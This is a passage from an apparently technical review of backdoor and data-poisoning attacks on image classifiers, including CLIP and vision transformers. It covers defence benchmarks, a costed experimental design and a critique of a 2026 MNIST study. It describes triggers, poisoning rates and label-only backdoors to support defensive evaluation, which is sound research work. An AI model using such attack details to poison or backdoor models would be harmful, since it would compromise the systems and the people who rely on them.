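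The two baseline methods date from 2018. Fine-tuning trains the network further on clean images, and fine-pruning removes parts of the network that seem to belong to the backdoor before fine-tuning it. None of the newer pruning methods beat fine-pruning overall. Only FT-SAM and SAU clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning, and both lost more accuracy on clean images. FT-SAM searches for weights that still work well after small changes. SAU searches for small image changes that give the same wrong answer in the network being repaired as in the original, then trains the network to resist them.

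Dunnett and colleagues also measured how well each method restored the correct labels of triggered images:

> recovery difference ratio = (clean accuracy before repair − accuracy on triggered images after repair) / clean accuracy before repair.

If a network has a clean accuracy of 60% and classifies 45% of triggered images correctly after repair, the ratio of the accuracy drop to clean accuracy is 15/60, or 25%. A perfect repair would give 0%. For most of the methods examined closely, the ratio rose from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to GTSRB (43) to TinyImageNet (200).

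Wu and colleagues had found the same order in BackdoorBench, where low clean accuracy on TinyImageNet could explain part of it. That explanation is less likely here because Dunnett and colleagues' ratio adjusts for clean accuracy. The defender's supply of clean images doesn't explain the order, since at 100 images per class the defender had 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 20,000 on TinyImageNet. The datasets still differ in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes. Dunnett and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, which searches for a possible trigger for every class, only on CIFAR-10 because the computation it needs grows with the number of classes.

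The attacks used their default settings, so the experiments don't show how well the defenses would work against an attacker who adapted to them. Repeating a test with new clean images measures how much the results vary with the defender's data, but not with the attack.

Abad and colleagues more recently compared 16 defences and five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They included defences that act before or during training, and also tested each defence on unpoisoned data. The table shows four of their results on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and architectures.

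| Defence | What it does | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 1% poisons | Attack success, 1% poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | Works on the trained network | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Metasift | Selects training images that seem clean | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% |
| NAD | Trains the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% |
| Spectral Signatures | Discards training images with unusual features | 69.1% | 57.9% | 63.5% |

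An evaluation of a defence should report at least three figures: attack success, clean accuracy under attack and clean accuracy without an attack. Attack success alone is not enough. The defence AIBD scored almost perfectly on that measure, but the classifier it produced was wrong more than 96% of the time, even when there was no attack.

The ranking changed completely on ImageNet, where Metasift kept clean accuracy between about 66% and 80% and held attack success to 1% or less. The other defences failed to stop the attacks, ruined accuracy, or didn't finish within the time limit. Abad and colleagues used every defence's default settings, so better tuning might have helped some of them. But defenders can't easily tune these settings in practice, because they don't have the attacker's trigger and can't measure the attack success rate.

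These results make small datasets a poor basis for claims about large ones. Yet over 73% of the reviewed defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Only about 5% of the papers reported running time. In ten runs of one CIFAR-100 test, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied considerably for more than half of them.

### Victims built on pretrained models

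Many victims no longer train from scratch. Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties. For such a victim, the protocol must specify the exact pretrained model, which layers the victim retrains, and whether the attacker poisons the pretraining data or only the data for the new task. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes attacks on CLIP at both stages. Other classifiers that use a poisoned CLIP's features can also inherit its faults, as *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024) explains.

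An attack can succeed even when the pretrained model is clean and frozen and the attacker can affect only the new output layer. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) tested this on vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, using a backdoor attack that changes only training labels. The attacker had chosen the labels using a ResNet, a very different architecture. The attack succeeded 1.6% of the time with 150 changed labels and 40.2% of the time with 1,500, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 94.3%.

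Attacks on overall accuracy do much less harm to classifiers built on pre-trained feature extractors when the poisons have to resemble normal images, as *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* found for gradient cancelling.

Defences that work on convolutional networks don't reliably work on vision transformers. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, the Trap and Replace defence reduced attack success to about 7% on a DenseNet, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on a transformer. The way the attacker plants the backdoor may matter too. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested three sizes of vision transformer by fine-tuning clean pretrained models on poisoned data. According to the paper, what the model learned from clean data and what it learned from the backdoor are then separate from the start. This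 could make the test easier for a defence that works by separating the two.

Vision transformers date from 2020 and CLIP from 2021, and Abad and colleagues say that research on backdoor defences has largely left transformers unexplored. There is too little evidence to predict how the latest pretrained models would respond.

### A design for 10, 100 and 1,000 classes

The following design tests gradient matching on ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch. It uses the series that kept class size fixed in the earlier test of class count, with 500 training images per class and 50 poisons. All images come from ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and the perturbation bound is 8/255.

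For each number of classes, the experimenter draws 100 cases at random. Each case needs one undefended victim, one network for the noise control, and two defended victims, one facing the original attack and one facing an adapted attack. All the cases share 20 clean networks and 20 defended clean networks, which the attacker can also use to make the poisons. Because the poisons replace their base images in the training set, the clean networks also serve as the control trained on the unmodified base images.

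Training time depends on the hardware. This estimate assumes that one GPU trains on 5,000 of these small images per second, that training lasts 90 epochs and that the defence doubles the training time. One undefended network then takes 1.5 minutes to train with 10 classes, 15 minutes with 100 and 2.5 hours with 1,000.

| Training runs | Number per class count | GPU hours, 10 classes | GPU hours, 100 classes | GPU hours, 1,000 classes |
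|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no defence | 100 | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
| Random noise | 100 | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
| Clean | 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Defended, original attack | 100 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Defended, adapted attack | 100 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Defended, clean data | 20 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 440 | 16.5 | 165 | 1,650 |

The whole experiment takes 1,320 training runs and about 1,830 GPU hours, or 76 days on one GPU. Making both the original and adapted poisons adds only about 13 hours in all, assuming each image pass takes as much compute as four ordinary ones. Each case needs 100,000 of these passes (250 adjustments × 8 starts × 50 poisons). A complicated defence could make adaptation much slower.

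Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days, or about an hour and a half each, which is close to the average for this design. Their reported experiments used about 78% of their available computing time, and preparation and failed runs used the rest. With the same overhead, this design would need almost 2,400 hours.

Dropping the 100-class test would save only 9% of the training time and leave no middle point to show a trend. The savings have to come from the 1,000-class runs, which take 90% of the time. The experimenter could make these cuts in order:

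1. Combine the noise controls. One network can train with random noise on the base images of all 100 cases, because the noise isn't aimed at any particular image. Twenty such networks replace 100 and save 200 hours. This adds noise to up to 1% of the dataset instead of 0.01%, so it is more likely to overstate the effect of noise than to hide it.
2. Test the original attack against the defence in 50 randomly chosen cases instead of 100. This saves 250 hours. The adapted attack matters more, so it keeps all 100 cases.
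3. Train 10 defended clean networks instead of 20, which saves 50 hours.
4. If the cost is still too high, use the same 50 cases for every 1,000-class test. This saves another 375 hours but raises the largest possible standard error from 5 to 7 points.

All four cuts together reduce the total to about 960 hours. Testing the defence only in cases where the undefended attack succeeded would save more hours but overstate the defence's effect, because some of those attacks succeeded by luck and would fail against a newly trained victim even without a defence.

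The design covers one attack, one architecture, one bound and one budget. A second architecture would double the compute. A second attack on the same base images could reuse the clean and noise runs, but would still need 300 more training runs per class count. Adding the series with the total fixed at 10,000 images is a better use of extra time, because its three datasets would take only about 100 hours.

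### A 2026 study of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested two simple attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of ten classes of clothing. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each dataset. They attacked logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. One attack gave randomly chosen training images random wrong labels. The other, a backdoor, put a white 3 × 3 square in the corner of images and changed their labels to class 0. Both attacks used poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

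The backdoor succeeded at least 96.67% of the time in every test, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 3.3 points. Random wrong labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST by up to 7.05 points but hardly affected the random forest.

The paper meets several requirements of the protocol. Khan and Abusaqer define both attacks clearly, exclude class 0 images from the backdoor's success rate, train clean versions of all three classifiers and give the random seed. They also say that they tested no defences.

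The budget is harder to interpret because it is given only as a percentage. If 5% refers to the whole training set, the attacker made 400 poisons. If it refers only to images outside class 0, the number is about 360. Either way, roughly a third of the training images labelled 0 carried the trigger at the lowest rate, and about two thirds did at the highest. The trigger was also easy to learn, since the corner of an MNIST image is nearly always black. A test with 5 or 20 poisons would have been more informative about how few an attacker needs.

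The results lack two controls for the backdoor: the clean classifiers' predictions on triggered images, and a classifier trained on the same false labels without the square. Because success rates are near 100%, neither control is likely to overturn the main result. The false labels could still explain some of the lost clean accuracy, and the paper doesn't report accuracy for class 0 separately.

All the results come from one seed, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between seeds. On Fashion-MNIST, random wrong labels lowered the support vector machine's accuracy by 5.15 points at a rate of 5%, 6.60 at 10% and 6.00 at 20%. The random forest lost at most 0.75 points in any test. With 2,000 test images, its accuracies have standard errors of 0.5 to 0.8 points, so its small losses may be due to chance.

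Both datasets have ten classes, and Khan and Abusaqer tested only one adversarial label, so the study can't show how class count or the choice of label affects an attack. It does show that three simple classifiers can learn a visible trigger and keep most of their clean accuracy, at least when about a third of the images with the adversarial label carry the trigger.
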